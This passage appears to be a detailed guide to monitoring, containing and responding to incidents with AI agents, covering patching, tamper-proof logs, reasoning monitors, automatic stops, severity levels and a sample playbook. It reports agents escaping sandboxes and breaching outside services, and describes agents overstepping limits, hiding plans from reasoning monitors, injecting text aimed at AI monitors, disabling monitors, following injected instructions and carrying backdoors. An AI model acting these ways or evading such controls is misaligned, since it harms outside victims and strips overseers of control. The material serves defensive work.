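Publishing needs another safeguard because a public release can harm people outside the company, as the malicious code in the British test could have done. Agents should have no credentials for public registries, and the gateway should block uploads to those registries. When the company wants to release a package, a person approves it and the build system publishes it.

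Reviewing every change takes a lot of time. If ten agents each propose 20 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. A company can automatically merge changes that cannot affect running software, such as spelling corrections in a user manual. It must still review changes to agents' instruction files, which look like documentation but can change what an agent does. If it has too few reviewers for the remaining changes, it should have its agents propose fewer.

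### How quickly to install security fixes

A waiting period keeps out malicious releases but also delays security fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's threat researchers measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first attack in 2018. The average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which means that attacks now begin, on average, before a patch exists.

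*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a less alarming measure. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, identified 495 vulnerabilities that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 23 percent on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the choice of statistic, since a few flaws exploited long before a patch can pull down an average but barely change a median.

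For that 23 percent, no patch deadline is short enough, and the operator has to rely on isolation and monitoring. Fast patching helps with the rest. AI software belongs on the patch list too. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products, and attackers broke into one of those products, LangFlow, and collected credentials.

AI is also increasing the number of flaws to fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI tools find more flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The number of published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from one half-year to the next, while the number exploited rose only 10 percent. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for all flaws. So far, the main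 difficulty is picking out the few urgent patches from a much longer list.

CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that sorts flaws this way for US federal agencies. It considers whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. If a flaw is at the most serious level on all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether somebody has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Less urgent flaws get two weeks or two months, according to Paubox, and the least urgent can wait for the next major upgrade. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade.

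Three days is ambitious by current standards. CyberScoop also cites a Verizon study in which organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, with a median time of 43 days. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) sets an even shorter deadline for high-threat environments, asking for patches within 48 hours if the vendor calls a flaw critical or a working exploit exists.

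An AI platform should adapt two of CISA's criteria. A package server that only sandboxes can reach isn't publicly exposed, but the agents in those sandboxes may attack it, so the operator should treat it as if it were on the internet. The operator should also assume that attacks can be automated. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, makes this the default unless a provider has evidence otherwise. An operator could start from these deadlines:

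| Flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers or agents can reach it, and a working exploit exists | 48 hours |
| Attackers or agents can reach it and could gain full control, but no exploit is known | 7 days |
| Only trusted staff and services can reach it | 30 days |
| Little effect even if exploited | Next rebuild |

Urgent patches skip the waiting period but still go through the signature check and the scan. The operator installs them on a few machines first and on the rest a few hours later.

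If no patch exists, or installing it would break something important, the operator can block the vulnerable function or restrict who can reach the service. FedRAMP accepts such measures in place of a full fix if they prevent automated exploitation or make the flaw unreachable from the internet. If a flaw in the top row still has neither a patch nor a tested workaround after 48 hours, the operator should disconnect the service. It should do so immediately if there are signs of an attack. The service's owner and the security team need to agree on this rule in advance, because the engineers whose work would stop have a strong incentive to ask for more time.

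Some services are easier to disconnect than others. If the package server goes offline, runs that already have their packages can continue, and new ones wait. Disconnecting the sign-in service would stop the whole platform and lock out the staff trying to repair it, so the operator should instead disconnect the sandboxes and leave the sign-in service running for a small group of administrators.

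## Monitoring agents and stopping them in time

When OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent that had reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run still continued for hours because the automatic stop failed. Operators have to build and test both the monitoring that detects when an agent has left its limits and the mechanism that stops it.

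### What to record

Each layer of the platform shows a different part of what an agent does:

| Layer | What to record | Warning sign from Maya's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, outputs, written reasoning, model version | It writes that it will look for a way around a block |
| Tool calls | Every request, its details, the result and any refusal | It asks to change a permission setting |
| Host | Programs started, files changed, attempts to gain administrator rights | Its test starts a program that scans other machines |
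| Network | Destination, time and volume of each connection, including name lookups | Its sandbox looks up an address that isn't on the allowlist |
| Identity | Credentials issued, renewed, used and refused | Its token turns up at the billing service |
| Cloud control plane (the service that manages machines and networks) | Changes to machines, firewall rules, accounts and storage | A new account appears that no engineer requested |

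A host log may not show why the agent started a program, and the model's output may not show whether its plan worked, so the operator combines the logs. The operator gives each run one identifier that appears in all of them and keeps the clocks synchronised.

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the host and the network. A TechRadar contributor objects that this list omits identity, even though a deployed agent acts through its tokens. The objection is reasonable because identity records come from systems the agent doesn't control. OpenAI's August plan includes identity and control-plane activity in the basic monitoring of all its research environments. However, participants in NIST's workshop warned that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised agent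 actions, as ExecutiveGov reports, and they wanted records of the model's reasoning as well.

### Keeping the records where the agent can't reach them

A log inside the sandbox helps with debugging, but an agent that takes over the sandbox can edit it. Investigators should therefore rely on records made outside the sandbox. The hypervisor records what the virtual machine does, the gateway records its traffic, and the authorisation server records the tokens it issues. If an agent reports that it only ran a test, but the gateway recorded 400 connections to a storage server, investigators should trust the gateway's log.

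The logs then go to storage under a separate account with separate administrators. The services that write them can add entries but can't change or delete any. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines that include write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage blocks edits and deletions until a set date. To detect missing or altered entries, an operator can also number the entries and include in each one a hash of the entry before it.

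An agent that can't edit a log may still be able to stop it, for example by crashing the program that sends the entries. Each log source should therefore send a short signal every minute, even when nothing happens, and a missing signal should raise an alert.

The programs that monitor the logs need protection too, because much of the text in the logs comes from the agent. If the monitor is an AI model, an agent could write a line telling it to ignore the next hour of logs. The agencies advise operators to treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor, according to the National Law Review. The monitor should have only the tools it needs to read evidence, raise an alert and trigger a stop.

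Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which may be too soon. A TechRadar contributor notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach, which would leave a victim with such a policy six days to save the evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's break-ins. A year seems a safer minimum for identity, network and control-plane logs, which take up much less space than full transcripts. Transcripts can contain passwords and customers' private text, so only a few people should be able to read them. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its log management guide for AI.

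### Signals that suit agents

Security software often learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. This works badly for agents, whose normal activity changes with every task. But the operator knows the task and can write down its scope before the run starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to give their monitor the scope of each exercise and to end any run that goes outside that scope.

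The scope for Maya's agent lists one repository, the package server and the test program. A request to any other service raises an alert even if that service refuses it, because the agent still tried to reach it. One refused request may be a typing error, but twenty different ones in a minute look like an attempt to get outside the scope.

Decoy credentials produce few false alarms because no task requires them. A decoy might be a database password in a settings file. It opens nothing, but any attempt to use it alerts the security team. Each run should have its own decoy, so that the alert identifies the source even if one agent passes the password to another. The agencies suggest planting these decoys, which they call canaries, to catch agents that have gone outside their intended bounds, and OpenAI is adding them too. A decoy works only if the agent finds it and tries to use it, and a capable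 agent may suspect a trap and leave it alone.

Contact between runs is another useful signal. Two runs working on unrelated tasks have no reason to write to and read from the same file, so the operator can record a link between any two that do and look for growing clusters of linked runs. New accounts, keys and scheduled jobs are even easier to spot as signs of trouble, because an ordinary run should never create any.

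A spike in token use (the amount of text a model reads and writes) is a weaker signal. CISA and four allied agencies recommend sending token-use figures to security monitoring systems because a spike may indicate data theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. But a hard task can also cause a spike, and an agent that works slowly won't cause one.

### Reading the model's reasoning

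Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check this text for signs of trouble. For example, an agent may write that it intends to get around a block several steps before it tries. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current system, in which small classifiers called activation probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A reviewing model then reads recent reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads the full transcript and can run code in isolation to check the evidence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, monitoring starts with the reviewing model instead of the probes.

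OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the same incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

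A model can also leave its intentions, such as a plan to cheat, out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges makes it harder to monitor. Training can make this worse if a grading program penalises suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore keep the written reasoning away from automated graders. Anthropic tries to do the same, but found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

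OpenAI said it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, according to IT Brief Australia. An alarming passage in a transcript is a good reason to investigate, but a clean transcript is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong, so the operator should still check the gateway's log.

Agents still need monitoring after they pass pre-release tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the cases it found last summer.

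### Why minutes matter

In the fastest intrusions that the security researchers at Unit 42 investigated for their 2026 report, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. CrowdStrike's 2026 report gives 27 seconds as the fastest breakout time for a criminal group, which is how long an intruder takes to spread from the first machine to another. Both figures come from a legal analysis on Mondaq. They describe extreme cases of outside attackers, so they don't predict how fast an agent on an AI platform would act, but they show that a response that takes hours can be too slow to stop real attacks.

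If an agent takes *r* harmful actions a second, the number it completes before containment is

*N* = *r* × (*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>stop</sub>)

with all the times in seconds. The life of a credential, which the earlier calculation counted separately, is part of the stopping time when the operator relies on blocking renewal. At one action a second:

| Time until the agent stops | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
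|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 9,000 | 900,000 |

The formula also gives the maximum time an operator has to respond. If an agent takes one harmful action per second and the operator can tolerate at most 100, the operator has 100 seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. That leaves almost no time for a person to read an alert, so the decision has to be automatic.

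Harm can grow faster than the formula implies. An intrusion that doubles the number of machines it controls every ten minutes goes from one machine to eight in half an hour and 64 in an hour. If a single action does the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, the platform has to stop the agent before it acts, because any response afterwards would be too late.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

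OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set two time limits in August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period.

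The second limit is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause. If the rule required proof of danger, a confusing incident could continue until somebody understood it. But the two limits add up to an hour, and detection could add more time. OpenAI is moving towards checking its frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes, so an action just after one check could go unseen until the next. In the worst case, 90 minutes would pass before a pause, longer than the 72 minutes in Unit 42's fastest cases, though an hour would have been soon enough in the July incident.

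By late September, OpenAI's guidelines for training called for a priority alert that pages someone and automatically pauses the affected run. If the automatic pause works, stopping a run after the most serious alerts no longer has to wait for a human decision.

In August, OpenAI's monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of the more capable Astra model with tools. By November, OpenAI had extended it to all internal deployments that use tools. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model use being monitored.

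Anthropic's system acts earlier. Since the summer, a classifier has monitored the company's internal hacking tests for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the three intrusions it disclosed in July took place in April, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

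Blocking a tool call before it runs prevents the harm, but the classifier has to decide from what the agent has done so far. An investigator who later sees the whole sequence can recognise a harmful plan even if each step looked harmless. Operators therefore need a quick check before every call for a short list of forbidden actions, and a slower review for patterns across calls. OpenAI's coding product has an optional check of the first kind, in which a second model reviews requests for wider permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on July runs that had taken place without this check, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

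### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Imagine a platform with a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous. Its detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others:

- 99 percent of 10 dangerous runs gives 9.9 true alarms.
- 0.1 percent of 999,990 harmless runs gives about 1,000 false alarms.

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector is very accurate. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes about 505 hours a day, which requires about 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

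Ten dangerous runs in a million is a plausible rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six, or about 43 in a million. Those runs were hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. With fewer dangerous runs, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

Suppose a second check confirms 95 percent of the true alarms and only 2 percent of the false ones. About 9.4 true alarms and 20 false ones remain, so nearly one in three is real, and two people could review them all. But the platform now misses a dangerous run about every two days, instead of every ten. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both rely on the same written reasoning, a model that hides its plan gets past both.

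OpenAI checks for dangerous activity that its first screen missed by sending a random 5 percent of what the screen cleared to the reviewing model. If the screen missed 20 dangerous runs in a month, the sample would include one of them on average. That is far too few to protect anyone, but over time OpenAI can use the samples to estimate the screen's miss rate, as long as the reviewing model recognises what the screen missed.

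People who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss alarms. At Anthropic, some human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, responders let an evaluation continue after an alert in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It would also help to require a specific innocent explanation, such as "the task asked the agent to scan these four machines", before anyone can close an alert.

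### Matching the response to the evidence

Stopping every flagged run would interrupt about a hundred harmless runs for each dangerous one. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, stopping makes sense when

*p* × (harm prevented) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of stopping a harmless run)

If the probability *p* that an alarm is real is 1 percent, stopping a run is justified only when the harm prevented is at least about 100 times the harm an unnecessary stop would cause, but at one in three, twice the harm is enough. A decoy may do better. If it catches only three of the ten dangerous runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, three of its four daily alarms are real, and the operator can safely let it stop runs automatically.

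An operator can lower the cost side too, by starting with responses that do little damage to a harmless run:

| Response | What it does | Effect on a harmless run | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slows the agent, for example to a tenth of its speed | It finishes late | One weak signal, such as unusual volume |
| Suspend credentials | Makes services refuse the agent, although its code keeps running | Some steps fail and need repeating | Use of a token outside the declared scope |
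| Freeze | Halts the virtual machine with its memory intact | It resumes later, though connections may drop | A decoy alert, several signals together, or an unanswered page |
| Terminate | Ends the run for good | It loses all work since the last save | A confirmed incident, or a freeze that fails |

Throttling limits how much an agent can do while responders decide how to act. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its responders, an agent could take 1,800 actions at full speed, but only 180 at a tenth of that speed. Throttling doesn't help when an agent needs only one more action to cause harm, so any incident involving model weights or outside systems should trigger an immediate freeze.

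Suspending an agent's credentials is more targeted than stopping a whole machine, and it can also end the agent's access to what may be a dozen services elsewhere. Some services will accept old tokens until they expire, so the gateway should also block the agent's traffic. Freezing the agent is usually better than terminating it immediately, because freezing preserves the contents of memory for investigators. If the agent has taken over the host, the operator must stop the host as well.

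The agencies recommend shutting down the affected run automatically and pausing similar agents. Runs of the same model on the same task have the same opportunities and often the same tendencies, and pausing them for an hour causes little disruption.

### A stop that works when other things fail

The stopping mechanism has to run on systems the agent can't control. The hypervisor can freeze the machine, the gateway can cut its traffic, and the authorisation server can refuse the agent's tokens. An operator should connect at least two of these to the same alarm. A separate program then checks that the traffic has ended, and triggers the next mechanism if it hasn't within, say, 30 seconds. Without this check, a run could continue for hours after a failed stop, as happened in September.

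The incident plan should authorize any responder on duty, in advance, to stop a run alone. Restarting a run should take two people. Automatic monitors can be allowed to freeze single runs and groups of linked runs, but letting them freeze the whole platform is risky because an attacker or an agent could shut it down by deliberately setting off false alarms. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, which would help when hundreds of runs misbehave at once.

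NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An operator could have the monitor for each high-risk run send a signal every minute, and have the hypervisor freeze the run after three missed signals. An agent would then gain nothing by disabling its monitor, but an ordinary fault could stop a large part of the platform. Using two monitors on separate machines reduces that risk, and low-risk runs can continue for a while with their network access off.

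Monitoring models also need computing power. If they share a quota with the agents they watch, a runaway group of agents could use it up. The allied guidance on token use puts cyber defence and incident response in the top tier for capacity and lets routine tasks such as drafting emails slow down at busy times.

Only a test shows whether these measures work together. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that in one of CISA's recent simulated attacks, its team broke into several workstations and moved through the organisation's network without the security centre flagging it. At a second organisation, the security centre caught and isolated the team's first attempt.

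An AI operator can run a small version of this test every day. A harmless test program, which the staff on duty can't tell from a real agent, uses a decoy password or requests a forbidden address. The operator measures the time until the alert, the decision and the last packet of traffic. An alert alone doesn't count as a pass. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* similarly recommends recording how long decisions took, whether containment worked and how it affected the service. Some tests should disable a monitor or leave a page unanswered, because the automatic rules have to act in those cases.

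### When stopping does harm

A training run can usually restart from its last checkpoint, so stopping it by mistake wastes computing time. Stopping an agent in a live service can leave a customer's task half finished. If the operator freezes an agent after 250 of 500 payments, the customer may not know which suppliers it has paid, and a careless restart could pay some of them twice. If the agent schedules hospital appointments, patients may arrive when nobody expects them.

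Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to build a decision tree for each system in advance. The tree should show what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For a live agent, the operator can first turn off the tools that make changes and leave the read-only ones running. The service can still answer questions while a person or an older model takes over urgent work. The tools should also ensure that each payment either completes or has no effect, and keep a list of completed payments.

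Good records let an operator shut down less of a system during an incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't see the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of the system than necessary. If logs link an alarm to one agent, one customer and three access tokens, the operator can suspend those and keep everyone else online. Without such logs, the operator may have to choose between stopping the whole service and letting the agent continue.

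## Writing and rehearsing the incident-response plan

A good alarm is of little use if the person who receives it doesn't know what they are allowed to do. An incident-response plan names the people who respond, gives them authority in advance and sets out their first steps.

Organisations have written incident-response plans since the Morris Worm, a self-copying program, knocked a large share of the early internet offline in 1988. Many still use a six-step sequence from the training organisation SANS: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Trent (2026) writes in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* that this model suits a time when incidents were rare and usually over in a day or two. A person would read the alert, isolate a machine, delete the malware and restore a backup.

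NIST dropped its own circular version of the sequence in April 2025, when Nelson and colleagues revised its incident response guide, SP 800-61r3. The guide now follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and how much risk the organisation accepts.
- Identify: list the models, machines and credentials, and look for weaknesses.
- Protect: limit access, isolate workloads and keep clean backups.
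- Detect: find and investigate suspicious activity.
- Respond: contain the incident and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover: restore the systems and check that they are safe to use.

NIST (2025) gives all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) a role in incident response. The first three happen mostly before an alarm, and the organization has to write its plan then too.

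Much of an ordinary incident-response plan applies unchanged to an AI platform. The operator still needs a duty rota, a contact list that works when the email system is down, clean backups and a written log of decisions. If a criminal steals an engineer's password, the operator responds as any other company would.

### Where an ordinary plan falls short

An ordinary incident-response plan assumes a human adversary whom responders try to lock out. When an AI agent exceeds its limits, there may be no intruder, because the company started the agent itself. The company may also be running hundreds of copies. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, therefore separates intentional AI failures, such as poisoned data, from unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions.

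The plan also assumes an intrusion whose starting point investigators can find in the logs. Poisoned training data may damage a model weeks or months before it first behaves oddly, according to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026). No log entry marks the change, and the model's outputs may shift so slightly that it looks like normal drift. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it a very large number of queries.

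A clean replay is not a reason to close an incident. Engineers usually expect to reproduce a fault before they fix it, but participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, ExecutiveGov reports. If an agent exceeds its scope in 2 percent of runs of a certain task, one replay will almost certainly look fine, and investigators would need 149 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

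According to MeriTalk, NIST's report on the workshop warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. "Incomplete" seems more accurate, because the six functions still describe the work but an operator has to add procedures for incidents with no attacker, no break-in and no repeatable fault.

### The ten federal practices, stage by stage

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adds AI to existing incident response doctrine, as the White House plan behind the work called for (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The agencies group their ten practices into five stages and link many of them to specific entries in the Cybersecurity Framework.

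The first of the two practices in the "prepare" stage covers technical controls, such as narrow permissions and single-use infrastructure, but parts of it also belong in the response plan. Operators give each agent instructions that clearly state its task and limits, which later help responders judge whether it exceeded them. They also write a control policy that pairs defined scenarios with responses, and build software to enforce it. One entry might read, "If a run uses a decoy password, freeze it."

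The second practice, which covers people, includes severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors. According to the National Law Review analysis, the operator makes a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and one assessment can cover several runs.

Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily for outside help on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established incident response firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A response firm knows how to trace an intrusion through a network, while a research group is more used to interpreting a model's behaviour. An operator could sign contracts with one of each before an incident.

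In the "detect" stage, operators define each agent's boundaries, monitor its activity (practice 3), and test and protect the monitors (practice 4). The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. The plan should therefore name the alerts that a person must always review.

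Practices 5 and 6 make up the "respond" stage, in which operators save evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. People verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. Operators also investigate similar agents, which may have taken part or got past the same control.

The "recover" stage has one practice, number 7, under which operators should complete the containment checks before a restart and record who accepted the remaining risk. Practices 8 to 10 cover reports to affected parties, the government and the public. Although "report" comes last in the list, reporting runs through the whole incident, according to the analysis in the National Law Review. If a plan leaves it until after recovery, affected parties could wait weeks to be told.

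### How the practices compare with other frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its AI Incident Response Framework in 2025. The framework adapts the usual incident-response cycle to AI systems, focusing mainly on attacks, and includes ready-made playbooks. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, also from 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and each other.

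The third, AI-IRS, comes from Japan AISI and assumes that incidents are inevitable. It argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe, or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. It proposes judging systems by observability and controllability.

| Document | Main audience | Subject | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-61r3 | Organisations of all kinds | Cybersecurity incidents | Agents that exceed their limits without an attacker |
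| Ten federal practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near-misses | A shared severity scale, and advice for victims |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework | Security teams that defend AI systems | Mainly attacks on those systems | Agents that misbehave unprompted |
| CISA playbook | AI developers, suppliers and users | Sharing information about incidents | Running the response inside a company |
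| AI-IRS | Senior managers, response teams and policymakers | Whether an organisation can see and control its AI systems | A list of best practices, which Japan AISI deliberately leaves out |

A developer of frontier models should build its plan on SP 800-61r3 and the ten practices. The Japanese criteria are useful for finding workloads that the plan can't yet handle. For each workload, the operator asks whether staff could reconstruct an agent's last hour of activity from the logs and stop the agent within a minute. If they couldn't do both, even a well-written playbook for that workload will probably fail.

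### Severity levels that a tired person can apply

The agencies ask operators to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale to future work. They mention two factors, the actions the agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. An operator could turn these into four levels:

| Level | Trigger (any one is enough) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A control blocks repeated attempts to get past a limit, or the agent writes a plan to do so and the run ends first | A security responder reviews it the same day |
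| Minor | The agent changes something outside its task, but only inside its own sandbox | The responder and the run's owner review it within an hour |
| Major | The agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it, reaches another run or an internal service outside its scope, or interferes with a monitor | The commander and all team leads join within 15 minutes |
| Critical | An unauthorised connection, message or payment reaches an outside party; weights leave their storage or run unmonitored; or a stop fails | As for major, and an executive and a lawyer join immediately |

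Each trigger is something a responder can find in a log or a transcript. A trigger such as "the agent is being deceptive" would be much harder to apply, because experts might argue for days about whether it had been met. If an incident seems to fall between two levels, the responder picks the higher one. Anyone may raise the level, but only the commander may lower it, and must give a written reason.

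### One commander, and permission to stop

During an incident, one person, the incident commander, makes the decisions and does no technical work. The commander doesn't have to be the most senior person on the call, and a good engineer who has practised the role is a better choice than a vice-president who hasn't.

Three leads report to the commander. The security lead knows the networks and credentials. The safety lead, from the team that studies the model's behaviour, interprets what the agent wrote and did. The model training lead knows what a stop will interrupt and whether the misbehaviour has already affected the weights. The plan lists each lead's name, phone number and deputy. These teams often work separately, which can be harmful in an emergency. After simulated attacks on two organisations, CISA advised reducing the internal silos and administrative friction that slow detection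 and response, according to ExecutiveGov.

The most important sentence in the plan gives responders permission to act. It could read: "The responder on duty may stop any training or evaluation run, at any hour, without asking anyone, and the company will not punish a mistaken stop made in good faith." The chief executive should sign that page. Without this signed permission, a junior engineer at three in the morning has to decide whether an uncertain alarm justifies stopping an expensive training run and perhaps losing their job.

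An engineer who stops a training run by mistake can waste a lot of money, but an occasional mistake is acceptable because failing to stop a run could lead to a break-in at another company. If a run uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each, a mistaken two-hour stop costs $40,000, plus the cost of redoing the work since the last checkpoint. A company with a mistaken stop every night would have to fix its alarms. A customer service that people depend on needs a separate rule, because stopping it can itself do harm.

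Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions about pausing or restarting a project. A junior responder could still stop a project at night. According to The Vanguard USA, senior leadership must be satisfied with the risk before work starts or resumes. Executives can approve the stopping rules in advance and help decide whether to restart after a serious incident.

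### Four hard cases

Responders should stop the agent before they classify the incident. The classification matters later because it affects who fixes the cause and which reports the company sends.

Suppose Maya's coding agent reads a bug report containing an attacker's hidden instruction to post the project's settings online, and the agent obeys. The agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't by itself a control incident, but it is still a cybersecurity incident. The US statutory definition includes violations of security and acceptable use policies, so it may apply even if the settings contained no secrets.

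A footnote in the guidance puts an intentionally backdoored model in the same category. If somebody secretly trained a model to copy credentials whenever it sees a certain phrase, that person directed the copying, perhaps months earlier. The agencies' approach makes sense for a developer looking for the cause. To fix a hijacked agent, engineers find the attacker's text or data and close the route it came in by. If nobody hijacked the agent, they have to look at its training, instructions and permissions.

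Responders may not know which of these happened. A backdoor can look just like bad behavior the model picked up in training. An agent may also follow an injected instruction and then go beyond it. For example, if the gateway blocks the upload and Maya's agent finds another way out that the attacker never mentioned, the agent has chosen its own method of reaching the attacker's goal. A sensible plan lets responders record the source as "unknown" or "both", and has them follow the procedure for control incidents until there is evidence of an attacker.

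In the third case, Maya's agent finds a colleague's password in an old log file and uses it to sign in to a test server. This is a control incident if the sign-in was significant and went beyond the agent's task, even though the password is valid and nobody hacked anything. The colleague's carelessness doesn't change that, because the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. But if Maya had told the agent to use any password it found in the logs, the action would be instructed, and the fault would lie with her instructions.

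In the last case, which looks like disobedience, Maya asks the agent to delete one temporary file, and the whole folder disappears. The responder compares the agent's request with the host's record of what happened. If the agent asked to delete only that file and a bug in the tool deleted the rest, the engineers who maintain the tool have to fix the bug. If the agent knew about the bug and used it to clear the folder, this was a control incident. Until somebody has checked the logs, the responder should treat it as a control incident.

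### The complaint that victims are left out

The TechRadar contributor calls the definition a blind spot, because hijacked and backdoored agents fall outside it. He also objects that the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, because by his account none of the outside victims was doing either when an agent reached it. He sells security services to companies like those victims, so he benefits if such companies feel unprotected.

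A hijacked agent's break-in still falls under the older rules for cybersecurity incidents, so his point about the definition is weaker than it sounds. Victims don't need to know why an agent attacked before they respond, and in the first hours they usually can't find out. The gap in the definition matters more inside a company that runs agents, where the security and safety teams may each leave a case to the other. Putting one commander in charge of both kinds of incident avoids this.

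He has a stronger case about the audience. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback on the draft came from a NIST consortium group focused on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, and most of the resulting advice is of little use to a hospital or a shop whose server an agent has attacked. Such an organization needs its own short plan, under which it publishes a security contact that developers can find, keeps an inventory of any agents it uses, and prepares to cancel the access tokens in its own systems. The contributor points out that the agencies ask a developer to revoke only the credentials the developer controls.

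### A sample playbook: an agent exceeds its scope

This playbook covers every agent in training, evaluation or internal use. The responder starts it when any one of these things happens:

- A run uses a decoy password or any other credential that nobody issued to it.
- The gateway records 20 different out-of-scope requests from one run within a minute, or a single out-of-scope connection that succeeds.
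- A run's monitor misses three signals in a row.
- A person outside the company reports suspicious activity from its systems.

| Minute | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
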